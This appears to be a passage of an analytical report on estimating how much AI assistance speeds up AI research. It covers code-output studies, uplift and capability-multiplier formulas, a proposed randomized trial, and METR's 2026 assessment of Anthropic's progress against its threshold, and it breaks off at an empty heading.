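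*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) found that the gains from AI tools shrink at each step from writing code to delivering software. The study covered more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. Among developers who had adopted every kind of tool, including agents that work by themselves, lines of code rose 17-fold and *commits* (saved sets of changes) rose 2.8-fold. The number of projects they worked on rose by 50%, and the number of *releases* (finished versions for people to use) rose by 30%.

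Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the steps that people still do themselves, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that neither is a good replacement for the other. They also looked at four large app stores and found more new apps but no increase in total use. The release data leave out most software that companies write for internal use, and one release may contain far more than another, so releases could understate the gain even as lines of code grossly overstate it.

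Kwa tried to get from a count of code to researcher uplift. Anthropic had reported that its contributors merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His simplest model is

uplift = M^β

where M is the growth in code output and β is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. With M = 8 and β = 0.5, the uplift is √8, or about 2.8. The model assumes that AI did nothing for the other half of their work.

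The estimated uplift barely changes if code is a better or worse substitute for other work than this model assumes. If more code is of little use without more thinking, researchers would have moved time out of coding, so AI must have made them more than 20 times as fast at coding for them to produce 8 times the code. The time this frees for other work keeps the uplift at about 2.75. If code is a good substitute for other work, researchers would have spent more time coding, so part of the eightfold growth would have come from extra hours, and the uplift is about 2.9.

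The weak point is the assumption that 8 times as many lines means 8 times as much code of the kind written before. In METR's first trial, developers who could use AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks (interval 1.2 to 2.6). Correcting for this, and assuming AI helps less with high-stakes code, Kwa estimates an uplift of 1.8 to 2.1. He also considers that some of the code may be barely useful and that researchers may spend too much time coding because it has become fun. His central estimate is about 2.5 from coding agents alone, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

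That is close to the 2.7 from discounting the staff survey, but the agreement may be luck. Kwa's formula would give an uplift of more than 4 for the 17-fold rise in lines of code on GitHub, while releases there rose 1.3-fold. Anthropic's researchers write code to run experiments and don't need to release it, so more of their extra code may turn into useful output than on GitHub. Still, the GitHub comparison makes the estimate less certain than its stability across Kwa's models suggests.

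Counts of research output can also overstate how much AI speeds up research. Researchers presumably run the experiments they think most promising first, so additional experiments will teach them less on average. A company that reports twice as many experiments per researcher has probably not doubled what its researchers learn.

### A trial that an AI company could run

None of these studies compares the same AI researchers with and without current AI. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, METR considers such an experiment hard to organize but extremely informative. METR has tested agents working alone on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The best two agents, which could spend up to $10,000 per run, made training 1% and 1.5% faster. These results are weak evidence of how much the same models help a person who knows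 when to use them.

An AI company could run the experiment more easily than METR. It could make participation part of the job and take tasks from its existing plans, so nobody could hold back the tasks that AI would help with most.

One group should use the newest model, and the other should use an older model with the tools that came with it, rather than no AI. Far fewer people would refuse to take part, and the result would match a counterfactual in which researchers have only the AI available at a fixed cut-off date. The older model should date from that cut-off. A company might prefer to compare each new model with the one before and multiply the results, but the errors then accumulate. In the earlier example of five successive speed-ups of 1.2, trials with just enough data to detect each one reliably would put the combined speed-up between about 1.9 and 3.3, so the company still couldn't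 be sure that its researchers were twice as fast.

**What to randomize.** Randomizing individual tasks gives the most data for the least disruption. The table shows roughly how many tasks a company would need for an 80% chance of detecting a given speed-up, based on scaling the confidence interval from METR's first trial. Trials usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm, but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends 0.5% for new claims about cause and effect.

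| True speed-up | Tasks needed, 5% standard | Tasks needed, 0.5% standard |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1,300 | 2,200 |
| 1.2 | 360 | 610 |
| 1.5 | 75 | 125 |
| 2 | 25 | 40 |

At about 15 tasks per person, as in METR's trial, 24 people could detect a speed-up of 1.2 at the 5% standard. Research tasks probably vary more in length than two-hour software fixes. If the variation is twice as large, the trial needs four times as many tasks. When the result is used for a safety threshold, missing a real speed-up is also a serious mistake, so I would use the 5% standard and publish the whole confidence interval.

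A trial of single tasks can't capture what people gain by choosing different work or running several agents at once. To measure those gains, the company has to randomize teams over longer periods. It can have every team work for one quarter with each model, in random order, and compare each team with itself. If a team's output in one quarter has a correlation of 0.7 with its output in the next, about 30 teams are enough to detect a gain of a fifth, compared with about 200 in the earlier calculation, which split the teams into two groups. Half the teams will use the newer model first and start the second quarter with code it helped to write, so the company should leave the first few weeks after the switch out of the comparison.

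**The outcome.** Lines of code and pull requests are unsuitable measures, for the reasons above. One option is to give every team the same goal, such as cutting the compute needed for a standard training run, and measure how far each one gets. This is objective, but progress is uneven. Contributors to the NanoGPT speedrun needed roughly 16 hours of work for each 1% gain and spent most of their time on ideas that failed, so a team's result in one quarter would depend heavily on luck. The other option is to have senior researchers judge the value of each team's work without knowing which model the team used. They should answer a concrete question, such as how many weeks the work would have taken with the older model. I would use the judges' answers as the main measure and progress on the common goal as a check. The company should settle these choices before the trial begins.

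Each team also needs a fixed allowance of chips for experiments, so that faster teams don't gain extra compute as well.

**Contamination.** People with the older model will be tempted to ask a colleague with the newer one for help. If they do a quarter of their tasks at the newer model's speed, a true speed-up of 1.5 will look like 1.36. The company can control access through staff accounts and check its logs for violations, but shared systems are harder to separate. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI reviewed 84% of pull requests by April 2026. If a similar system uses the newer model to review everyone's code, the teams assigned the older model are using the newer one too. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends randomizing groups that don't interact much, and preventing any change of model version during the trial.

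The company would lose some progress by running the trial. If the newest model makes teams 1.2 times as fast and 30 teams work without it for a quarter, the company loses as much work as five teams with the model would do in that quarter. If the model makes teams twice as fast, each team without it loses much more, but the company needs far fewer teams to detect the effect.

A quarter is probably too short for researchers to relearn how to work with the older model, so the measured uplift will be somewhat too high. Staff who resent losing the newest model may also work less hard, which would inflate the estimate further. The company could estimate both effects by keeping a few teams on the older model for a full year and checking whether the measured uplift shrinks.

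## Converting researcher uplift into a multiplier

A trial of this kind would measure a company's researcher uplift, but Anthropic's threshold and OpenAI's Critical threshold are about capability progress. To convert uplift into capability progress, an assessor first calculates the algorithmic multiplier, allowing for time spent waiting for experiments, and then the capability multiplier, allowing for the progress that comes from larger training runs.

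The same formulas also work in reverse. If a company claims that AI has doubled its capability progress, we can calculate how much faster its researchers must be working for the claim to be true.

### From uplift to capability progress

The step from algorithms to capability is a weighted average:

M = s + (1 − s) × m

M is the capability multiplier, m is the algorithmic multiplier, and s is the share of capability progress that would come from training compute if researchers had no AI assistance. (Kwa also uses M, but for the growth in code output.) For the developer that gains 10 units from each source, s is 0.5, so an algorithmic multiplier of 1.5 gives M = 0.5 + 0.5 × 1.5 = 1.25, as before.

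Estimating s means counting the doublings that compute and algorithms each contribute in a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year and that algorithmic efficiency grows three- to tenfold, which together put s between 0.38 and 0.59. Forethought estimates that efficiency doubles every six months, which puts s at half or slightly more. If compute is only tripling each year, as Kwa estimates, and algorithms improve tenfold, s is about a third. Because s has to describe the year as it would be without AI assistance, a chip shortage lowers it, and the same algorithmic multiplier then speeds up overall progress more.

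The step from uplift to algorithms needs an assumption about how researchers and chips combine. The usual choice is the Cobb-Douglas function from economics:

research effort = labor^a × experiment compute^(1 − a)

The exponent a, between 0 and 1, is the importance of labor. If labor rises by 1%, research effort rises by about a%. Suppose that algorithms improve at a pace proportional to research effort, and that AI multiplies labor by the uplift u but adds no chips. Then

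m = u^a

With a = 0.5, researchers have to work four times as fast to double algorithmic progress.

Estimates of a range from about a third to 0.55. Cotra treats labor and experiment compute as about equally important, which implies a value of 0.5. Kwa cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt for 0.55. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company buys the most productive mix of inputs, a equals labor's share of its research spending. They cite an estimate that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training models. A third could be too low, because a company that can't hire as many good researchers as it wants will spend less on them than they are worth to it.

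In spring 2026, Anthropic's staff typically estimated that AI made them about four times as productive. With a and s both 0.5, an uplift of 4 gives an algorithmic multiplier of 2 and a capability multiplier of 1.5. If staff overestimated as much as the developers in METR's first trial, the uplift was 2.7 and the capability multiplier about 1.3. Anthropic said at the time that AI was "well short of" doubling its overall pace of progress. Kwa points out that this is compatible with an uplift above 2, because uplift measures staff productivity rather than the overall pace of progress.

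The formula treats uplift as the same researchers working faster. Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a bubble in which researchers experience ten days for every day that passes outside. That would help more than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate. If AI acts more like extra colleagues than extra speed, the assessor has to reduce the uplift figure before putting it into the formula.

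### Working backward from a doubling

Rearranged, the formulas are

m = (M − s) ÷ (1 − s) and u = m^(1/a)

For capability progress to go twice as fast, M has to be 2. If a third of progress comes from compute, algorithms then have to improve 2.5 times as fast, and if half does, 3 times as fast. With a = 0.5, the required uplift is the square of these figures, so researchers have to work about 6 to 9 times as fast.

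Kwa expects a doubling at a much lower uplift, about 3.5. He applies Greenblatt's exponent directly to overall progress (2 raised to the power 1/0.55 is 3.52), without accounting separately for training compute. In the terms used here, an uplift of 3.52 doubles algorithmic progress but gives a capability multiplier of only 1.5 to 1.7. When training compute is included, Greenblatt's exponent implies that doubling capability progress takes an uplift of about 5 to 7. Anthropic's threshold refers to capability progress, so 3.5 is probably too low an estimate of the uplift needed to cross it.

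Cotra does include both steps. She calculates that a doubling requires algorithms to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She then widens the range to 2 to 3, because it is uncertain how much Anthropic has sped up and how much of the speed-up is due to AI. Squaring that range gives an uplift of 4 to 9. The lower end allows for less than a doubling, since an uplift of 4 gives a capability multiplier of 1.5 when half of progress comes from compute.

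Working backward from the speed-up in progress to researcher uplift magnifies errors. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had sped up 1.9-fold. If AI caused all of that speed-up, and a and s are both 0.5, the uplift was 7.8, with a range of 4 to 21. Cotra notes that the twelvefold gain Anthropic's staff reported fits her calculation surprisingly well. But a reported gain of fivefold or twentyfold would also have fit METR's interval, so the match is weak evidence.

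Working forward from uplift to the capability multiplier shrinks errors instead. If staff reported an uplift of 12 when the true figure was 8, correcting the error would lower the multiplier only from 2.2 to 1.9. A rough measurement of uplift can therefore be good enough if the assessor has the right formula and the right values of a and s, though both the formula and the values are open to dispute.

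### When ideas get harder to find

Researchers tend to make the easiest improvements first, so each further gain takes more work. Companies normally make up for this by adding staff and chips. If AI speeds up progress, researchers use up the easier improvements sooner, but the human staff grows no faster. Cotra concludes that the uplift has to keep rising to hold the new pace. She estimates that it would need to be perhaps 10 after several months of faster progress, but stresses that the figure could be substantially higher or lower.

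The size of this effect depends on the return to research, r, which relates growth in algorithmic efficiency to growth in research effort. The uplift needed to hold a given pace is

u = (m × 2^(d/r))^(1/a)

where m is now the pace of algorithmic progress relative to the old pace, and d is how many doublings ahead algorithms are of where they would have been without AI.

The developer with 10 units from each source, whose algorithms normally double in efficiency once a year, needs m = 3 to double its capability progress. That takes an initial uplift of 9. After three months at the tripled pace, its algorithms are half a doubling ahead of where they would normally be. With the return of 1 that Cunningham and colleagues use, keeping that pace now takes 1.4 times as much research effort, which requires an uplift of 18. After six months, it requires an uplift of 36.

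Cotra's figure of 10 is at the low end of what this formula gives. A developer that started with an uplift of 6.25 would need an uplift of 10 once its algorithms were a third of a doubling ahead, which would take less than three months. The required uplift grows more slowly if the return to research is higher. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for three subfields of AI research, though it warns that the data are limited. With a return of 1.5, the developer would need an uplift of 14 after three months and 23 after six.

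The two comparisons in Anthropic's July 2026 threshold can therefore give different multipliers. Suppose the uplift stays at 9 until algorithms are a full doubling ahead. If the company then lost its AI assistance, algorithmic progress would drop to a third of its current pace, so that comparison still gives a multiplier of 3. But algorithms are improving only 1.5 times as fast as they did before AI, and capabilities only 1.25 times as fast. The result depends on whether the comparison without AI keeps the algorithms that AI helped find.

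Growth in chips has the opposite effect. Kwa describes a company whose compute grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. He calculates that AI research would run 5.1 times as fast, with AI assistance contributing a factor of 2 and the extra chips about 2.5. This ignores ideas getting harder to find, so 5.1 is better read as the growth in research effort. A threshold that counts only AI's contribution would still leave out half or more of that increase.

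### When researchers run out of chips

Cobb-Douglas implies, perhaps wrongly, that faster researchers always bring faster progress, however few chips they have. If every idea needs a large experiment and the chips are already in use, extra labor soon stops helping.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, here ε. It is 1 for Cobb-Douglas. Above 1, good researchers can largely make up for missing chips, for instance by designing small experiments that answer the same question. Below 1, they can't. The general formula, known as a *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function, is

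m = (a × u^ρ + 1 − a)^(1/ρ), with ρ = 1 − 1/ε

The exponent a has become a weight, and it still gives the effect of a small increase in labor at the start. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the formula reduces to

m = 2u ÷ (u + 1)

An uplift of 4 now multiplies the speed of algorithmic progress by 1.6, an uplift of 9 by 1.8, and an uplift of 100 by 1.98. The multiplier always stays below 2. If half of capability progress comes from training compute, the capability multiplier therefore stays below 1.5, and if a third does, it stays below 1.67. On these assumptions, no AI assistant could make a company reach a twofold threshold just by making its researchers faster.

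This makes the assumption testable. If capability progress has doubled and AI caused nearly all of the increase, an elasticity of 0.5 with equal weights can't be right. A doubling requires an elasticity above about 0.61 if half of progress comes from compute, or above about 0.57 if a third does. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence of this kind, but it isn't decisive because the lower end of its interval is exactly 1.5 and causes other than AI may account for part of the increase. The ceiling also depends on the weights. If labor had a weight of 0.7 instead of 0.5, the algorithmic multiplier could reach 3.3 and the capability multiplier almost 2.2.

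Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity from how much AI companies spend on chips and staff. Chips have become much cheaper relative to staff, so if the two are easy to substitute, companies should now use far more compute per employee. The data are 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, which implies that when staff become twice as expensive relative to chips, companies use about six times as much compute per person.

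But models have grown, and an experiment at close to full scale needs more compute each year. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a second version of the model, in which the input alongside labor is the number of near-frontier experiments rather than the amount of compute. This version gives an elasticity of −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labor achieves nothing without extra experiments. The two versions give different results because the price of a unit of compute fell, while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages.

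Neither figure deserves much trust. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed it was one third of training compute at every company in every year, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier experiments a company can run essentially constant, so the data can't show what happens when a company can run more. Headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and salary websites. Whitfill and Wu prefer the data behind the first version, but note that if that version were right, adding training compute to the analysis should not have changed the answer. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

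Researchers' accounts support the idea of a bottleneck. Most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* said the main constraint on going faster was the time experiments take to run. One said that abundant labor would not bring an enormous speed-up because a backlog of experiments was already waiting for chips. That backlog shows that chips are scarce now, but it is weaker evidence of how well researchers could adapt, for example by dropping the least useful experiments.

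Forethought has elsewhere estimated that full automation of AI research would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. It based this estimate partly on a Cobb-Douglas model and partly on surveys of researchers. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, progress could be at most twice as fast, the bottom of that range.

### When AI chooses better experiments

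A company short of chips can also get more out of each experiment. People in the field call the skill involved *research taste*, meaning the ability to pick worthwhile problems, design informative experiments and interpret the results. If AI improves taste, a given number of chips does the work of more. Writing t for the factor by which better choices stretch the chips, the Cobb-Douglas formula becomes

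m = u^a × t^(1 − a)

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this skill with eight AI research tasks, such as choosing the training data for a small language model. In each run, the AI system under test proposed experiments and drew conclusions from them, while the same separate coding agent always implemented them. Each run could use one Nvidia H100 chip for up to 40 hours. The standard for each task was the best attempt by a human expert. There were 24 experts, at least two per task, and they worked with the same coding agent under the same limits.

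The main measure, the compute multiplier, is the chip time an expert needs to reach a given result divided by the chip time a model needs to match it. If the expert took 20 hours of chip time to reach a score that a model reached in 10, the model's multiplier is 2. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 2.3, with an interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The best multiplier had doubled about every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for an average expert run.

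If t were 2.3, the uplift required for m = 3 would fall from 9 to about 4. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling on the algorithmic multiplier would rise from 2 to 4.6, because better choices have the same effect as additional chips. So a measured doubling doesn't prove that labor and compute substitute well for each other, since it could also occur with poor substitution if AI has made experiments at least 1.5 times as productive.

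The true factor inside a company is probably below 2.3. It should compare a company's researchers with AI to the same researchers without it, and a leading company's researchers may choose experiments better than the recruited experts did. The tasks were also small, and each came with a fast and reliable score, which real research problems often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method on four tasks, the multipliers of two models fell by about half. The drop was not statistically significant, and the experts might also have done worse without the score, but they were never tested that way.

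The trend also depends on the measure. The compute multiplier measures how quickly a model matches the expert's result, not how far it goes beyond it. When measured by the quality of the final result, performance doubled about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. This suggests that AI has become much faster at matching what a good researcher could achieve in a week, but has not improved as much at going further. Jaffe and Sherburn also had a model label 540 submissions for originality, and it found none that introduced a new component. The human submissions contained none either, so the tasks may leave little room for invention.

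If staff estimate their uplift by asking how long their work would have taken without AI, the answer may already include the benefit of better experiments. An assessor who also uses a separate value for t could count that benefit twice, so they should make sure that u covers only speed.

The AI Futures Model, the successor to the forecast behind *AI 2027*, also separates taste from coding. According to Kwa, it combines labor and compute in a roughly Cobb-Douglas way, so it has no fixed ceiling on what faster researchers can achieve. Jaffe and Sherburn report that, once AI has automated coding in the model, the speed of later progress depends heavily on how quickly research taste improves as AI becomes more capable. If taste improves fast enough, each doubling of AI's contribution comes sooner than the last, even if nothing else improves.

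Jaffe and Sherburn put their own measurement of taste into the model. In their data, taste doubles every 4.6 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, compared with about every 8 points under the settings Kokotajlo chose in August 2026. At 14 points a year, that is a doubling every four months instead of seven. The share of simulations in which taste alone sustains the acceleration rose from 51% to 88%, and the median date for superintelligent AI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that results from small tasks on one chip carry over to a company's research, and that skills they did not measure, such as choosing which problems to work on, improve just as fast. The exercise is better evidence of how sensitive the model is to taste than of when superintelligence will arrive.

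### Which input matters most

The table starts from a case where an uplift of 9 exactly doubles capability progress, then changes one input at a time. The first results column shows the speed of capability progress relative to its pace without AI.

| Input changed | Capability progress with an uplift of 9 | Uplift needed to double it |
|---|---|---|
| None (s = 0.5, a = 0.5, ε = 1) | 2.0 | 9 |
| Compute supplies a third of progress (s = 1/3) | 2.3 | 6 |
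| Compute supplies more of it (s = 0.6) | 1.8 | 12 |
| Labor matters less (a = 1/3) | 1.5 | 27 |
| Labor matters slightly more (a = 0.55) | 2.2 | 7 |
| Labor replaces chips poorly (ε = 0.5) | 1.4 | No uplift is enough |
| Labor replaces chips fairly poorly (ε = 0.7) | 1.7 | 26 |
| Labor replaces chips easily (ε = 2.58) | 2.6 | 6 |
| AI more than doubles what each experiment yields (t = 2.3) | 2.8 | 4 |
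| Algorithms are already one doubling ahead (d = 1, r = 1) | 1.25 | 36 |

The required uplift depends least on compute's share of progress, which outsiders can estimate best. It depends most on the elasticity of substitution between labor and chips, which can move it from about 6 to infinity within the range of existing estimates. The elasticity matters less when the uplift is small. With an uplift of 2, the capability multiplier is 1.17 if the elasticity is 0.5 and 1.23 if it is 2.58. Companies could therefore ignore the elasticity while AI helps only a little, but it becomes decisive as the multiplier approaches a threshold of 2.

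Because the elasticity is so uncertain, an assessor shouldn't rely on converted uplift alone to judge whether a company has crossed a threshold. The conversion is more useful for checking whether a company's figures are consistent. If a company reports that AI has doubled its capability progress but its trials show an uplift of only 3, the formulas give a capability multiplier of 1.4 to 1.5. Either AI is also improving the choice of experiments, or something other than AI caused much of the speed-up. If the company instead reports an uplift of 12 and an unchanged pace of progress, its staff may be overestimating their speed, its researchers may be waiting for chips, or ideas may have become harder to find. The company could test whether a chip shortage is the cause by giving a few teams more chips and seeing whether their progress picks up.

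## An assessment followed through: Anthropic in 2026

Anthropic published several estimates in 2026 of how much AI was speeding up its research, then let METR examine its internal data, so outsiders can see how these methods work on a real company. In February, Anthropic judged the risk from AI that automates research to be very low. In November, it told investors that it had met its threshold for a doubled pace of progress. Its estimates rose partly because its models improved and partly because Anthropic and METR changed what they measured and which models they counted.

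### The February risk report

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 and all weaker Anthropic models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. Most of its evidence was unpublished. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* mentions tests of the models' research skills, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration, and a staff survey.

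In May, METR concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim. METR criticized the design of the survey and found that Anthropic had counted one person's missing answer as a "no". Anthropic's surveys at the time had fewer than 20 respondents, so a single answer could change a result by more than five percentage points.

METR also objected to the argument itself. Anthropic had asked whether AI could fully automate research, and METR pointed out that AI could speed up research substantially before then. METR's interviews with Anthropic's staff later in the year supported this objection. The staff said that AI was speeding up their work mainly by assisting them.

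METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but for its own reasons. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself since the model's release, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated any important field. On Anthropic's evidence alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. METR's tests are stronger evidence than the lack of public reports, because a company could automate much of its own research without outsiders hearing of it.

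METR published two versions of its review because Anthropic planned to revise the report. It recommended reading the original version, which covers the report as METR first received it. It also advised Anthropic to survey more people, give them more finely graded answer choices, and publish evidence that would show a speed-up earlier.

### Estimates from April to October

Anthropic's next major release, Claude Mythos Preview, scored well above the trend of the company's earlier models. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, and its staff estimated in a survey that the model made them about four times as productive. Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and say how long people had spent answering it, or to drop such surveys if Anthropic gave them little weight. Redwood also wanted senior people, such as Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan,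 to give precisely defined estimates and explain their reasons.

Like Todd, Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* suggested an unusually large training run as a possible explanation. It cited leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. It added that Anthropic might tune its models more closely to the tests in its own index than to those in Epoch AI's, which would inflate its internal scores. Nobody outside the company could test the compute explanation in April, because doing so required compute figures and the scores of later models.

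In June, Anthropic reported the eightfold rise in merged code that Kwa later used to estimate researcher uplift. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the figure as "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" but still treats it as a sign of acceleration. Neither the fourfold estimate nor the eightfold rise measures capability progress, which Anthropic's threshold is based on.

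Anthropic's August risk report came closer to measuring the speed-up. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic wrote that AI had significantly sped up its research but had not yet doubled its speed. Anthropic was less confident of this than before, because its most concrete tests of research tasks had begun to saturate. *wunan's shortform* had already passed on the objection that all the research tests in an earlier system card were close to saturation, so the card contained little evidence against an imminent, dramatic speed-up.

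According to Zinner, Anthropic also wrote in August that leading indicators pointed to an acceleration "by less than a factor of 2". It was fairly confident that AI had not caused the speed-up in 2025, but believed AI had since been a key factor in sustaining the faster pace.

METR also saw a private version of the August report and calculated that its figures implied a speed-up of 1.97. That is literally "less than a factor of 2", but most readers would have imagined a wider margin, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to measure with benchmark scores. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Boston 25 News, 2026) quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

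The August report covered models up to July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that these models posed little risk of catastrophe, even though it thought they might have crossed the threshold. These judgments are compatible because the threshold is meant as an early warning. Zinner adds that most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking the July models had not crossed it.

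Anthropic's autumn system cards contained lower figures. Zvi reports an estimate of at least 1.5 in the card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, and about 1.7 in the card for Claude Haiku 5.5. The 1.5 was a minimum, and these estimates depend on which models the analyst includes, so the sequence 1.97, 1.5 and 1.7 may not show a slowdown followed by a recovery. An assessor who compares a company's successive figures first has to check which models each one includes, especially if the company has unreleased models that are better than its public ones.

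### METR's eleven weeks of access

METR's staff assessed Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, according to uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German reprint of METR's summary. Anthropic gave them data on its main training runs and its reinforcement learning, training compute by area, and benchmark scores for internal models. It also shared its own analyses of the speed-up and its forecasts for future models, and METR interviewed the staff responsible. METR did not have unrestricted access, but Rodriguez notes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic shared much more than METR had expected. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

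At the outset, METR's team thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because research has diminishing returns and progress depends partly on training compute. Zvi notes that Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher cited earlier, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

After seeing the data, most of the METR staff on the project concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They limited this claim to well-specified tasks, and a true figure of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. The staff had changed their minds, which counts in METR's favor because they were not looking to confirm what they already believed. Some disagreement remained within the team.

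METR's main measurement used the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data included three unreleased models, which Anthropic finished training in July, between August and September, and between September and October, according to The Indian Express. METR had more models from after October 2025 than Anthropic had in April, so the result depends less on any one of them. METR also had the score of an unreleased model from 2022.

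The interval of 1.5 to 2.8 reflects uncertainty about the change in the AECI trend. METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 also allows for the possibility that the index is a poor guide to capability. Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, report METR's concern that the acceleration might be limited to tasks that a program or a language model can grade, and that progress on messier work could be slower. METR warned that the acceleration could also be underestimated, because some growth rates had risen further in recent months and the index had sometimes understated how fast the models' real-world effects were growing.

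Four days after METR published, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, which allows a rough check against scores from outside the company. On Epoch AI's index, Anthropic's best model scored 150 in late November 2025, and Fable 5.2 scored 174 a little under a year later. That is a gain of about 25 points a year, 1.8 times the trend of 14 points a year for the best reasoning models. Measured from the industry's best score in November 2025, about 153, the gain is about 21 points a year, or 1.5 times the trend. METR's figures were 1.9 for Anthropic alone and 1.4 for all developers together. The agreement is encouraging, but Epoch AI's trend is a different baseline from METR's, and both ratios calculated here depend on a single model at the end of the period.

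METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up. The size of Mythos Preview therefore probably doesn't explain the whole year's speed-up, although it could still explain part of the jump in April. If compute was growing no faster than before, better algorithms must account for all of the acceleration. They would have had to improve about 2.3 times as fast as before if compute supplies a third of progress, or about 2.8 times as fast if it supplies half.

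In October, users of Anthropic's best internal model reported a twelvefold gain, double what staff had estimated a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. METR treated the polls as weak evidence. The ratio between the two estimates may be more useful than either figure, because if staff overestimate by the same factor each time, the error cancels. However, the people using the newest internal model may be the ones whose work AI helps most.

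**Bottlenecks.** METR looked for anything that would stop further progress within the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data, a shortage of chips for training and experiments, or limits on how far algorithms can improve. It found no evidence of a significant obstacle and concluded that there was a considerable risk of even faster acceleration. But it was not confident in this finding, because its understanding of several bottlenecks had changed more than once as it received more detailed information. Zvi points out that Anthropic removed the analysis of bottlenecks from the public version.

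### How much of the speed-up METR attributed to AI

According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the speed-up in October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. METR thought AI's share had grown over time and that other causes had probably mattered a great deal in late 2025. A wave of hiring, a large new source of data or a research breakthrough may have started the acceleration, but METR did not think these could explain why it lasted.

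The reasoning is plausible, since the effect of a single breakthrough should fade, whereas AI assistance improves with every new model. But a series of breakthroughs, each arriving as the effect of the last one faded, would also produce a year of fast progress. Ruling this out would require knowing what the improvements were and how researchers found them, which is the kind of information Anthropic withheld.

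The 80% is a share of the *increase* in pace, so it is not itself the capability multiplier. If Anthropic's old pace is 1 and its new pace is 1.9, the increase is 0.9. AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 0.72, and other causes account for the remaining 0.18. Without AI, the pace would be 1.18, so the capability multiplier is 1.9 ÷ 1.18, or about 1.6.

This assumes that AI contributed nothing before October 2025, which is unlikely. The four researchers surveyed in late 2024 estimated that AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.15. If that was its effect throughout the baseline period, the old pace without AI would have been 0.87, today's pace without AI would be 1.05, and the multiplier would be about 1.8. METR's finding that AI has "doubled" Anthropic's progress is therefore better read as meaning that the pace doubled, mainly because of AI, than that the multiplier is 2.

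### What Anthropic withheld

Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether its findings depended on that information. METR could also publish its overall conclusions about risk. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

METR acknowledged that the public had to rely on its judgment far more than would be ideal. It also wrote that much of the withheld evidence had several plausible interpretations. This ambiguity matters more than how much Anthropic removed, because readers have to trust how METR weighed the evidence as well as its honesty in reporting it. Another team might have arrived at a different figure.

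Sam McCandlish defended the redactions as a way to avoid helping other developers go faster, and argued that publishing the details would worsen the risks that worried METR. In the statement that ETV Bharat reprints, he added that METR had complete independence, that many of its conclusions matched his own, and that Anthropic was still weighing the pros and cons of the redactions.

The argument is reasonable, but it would justify the most secrecy when AI is speeding up research the most, which is when outsiders most need to check. A second team with the same access could have tested METR's conclusions without publishing more of the evidence. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, as NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes, and so helps decide whether the company has crossed its threshold.

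### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

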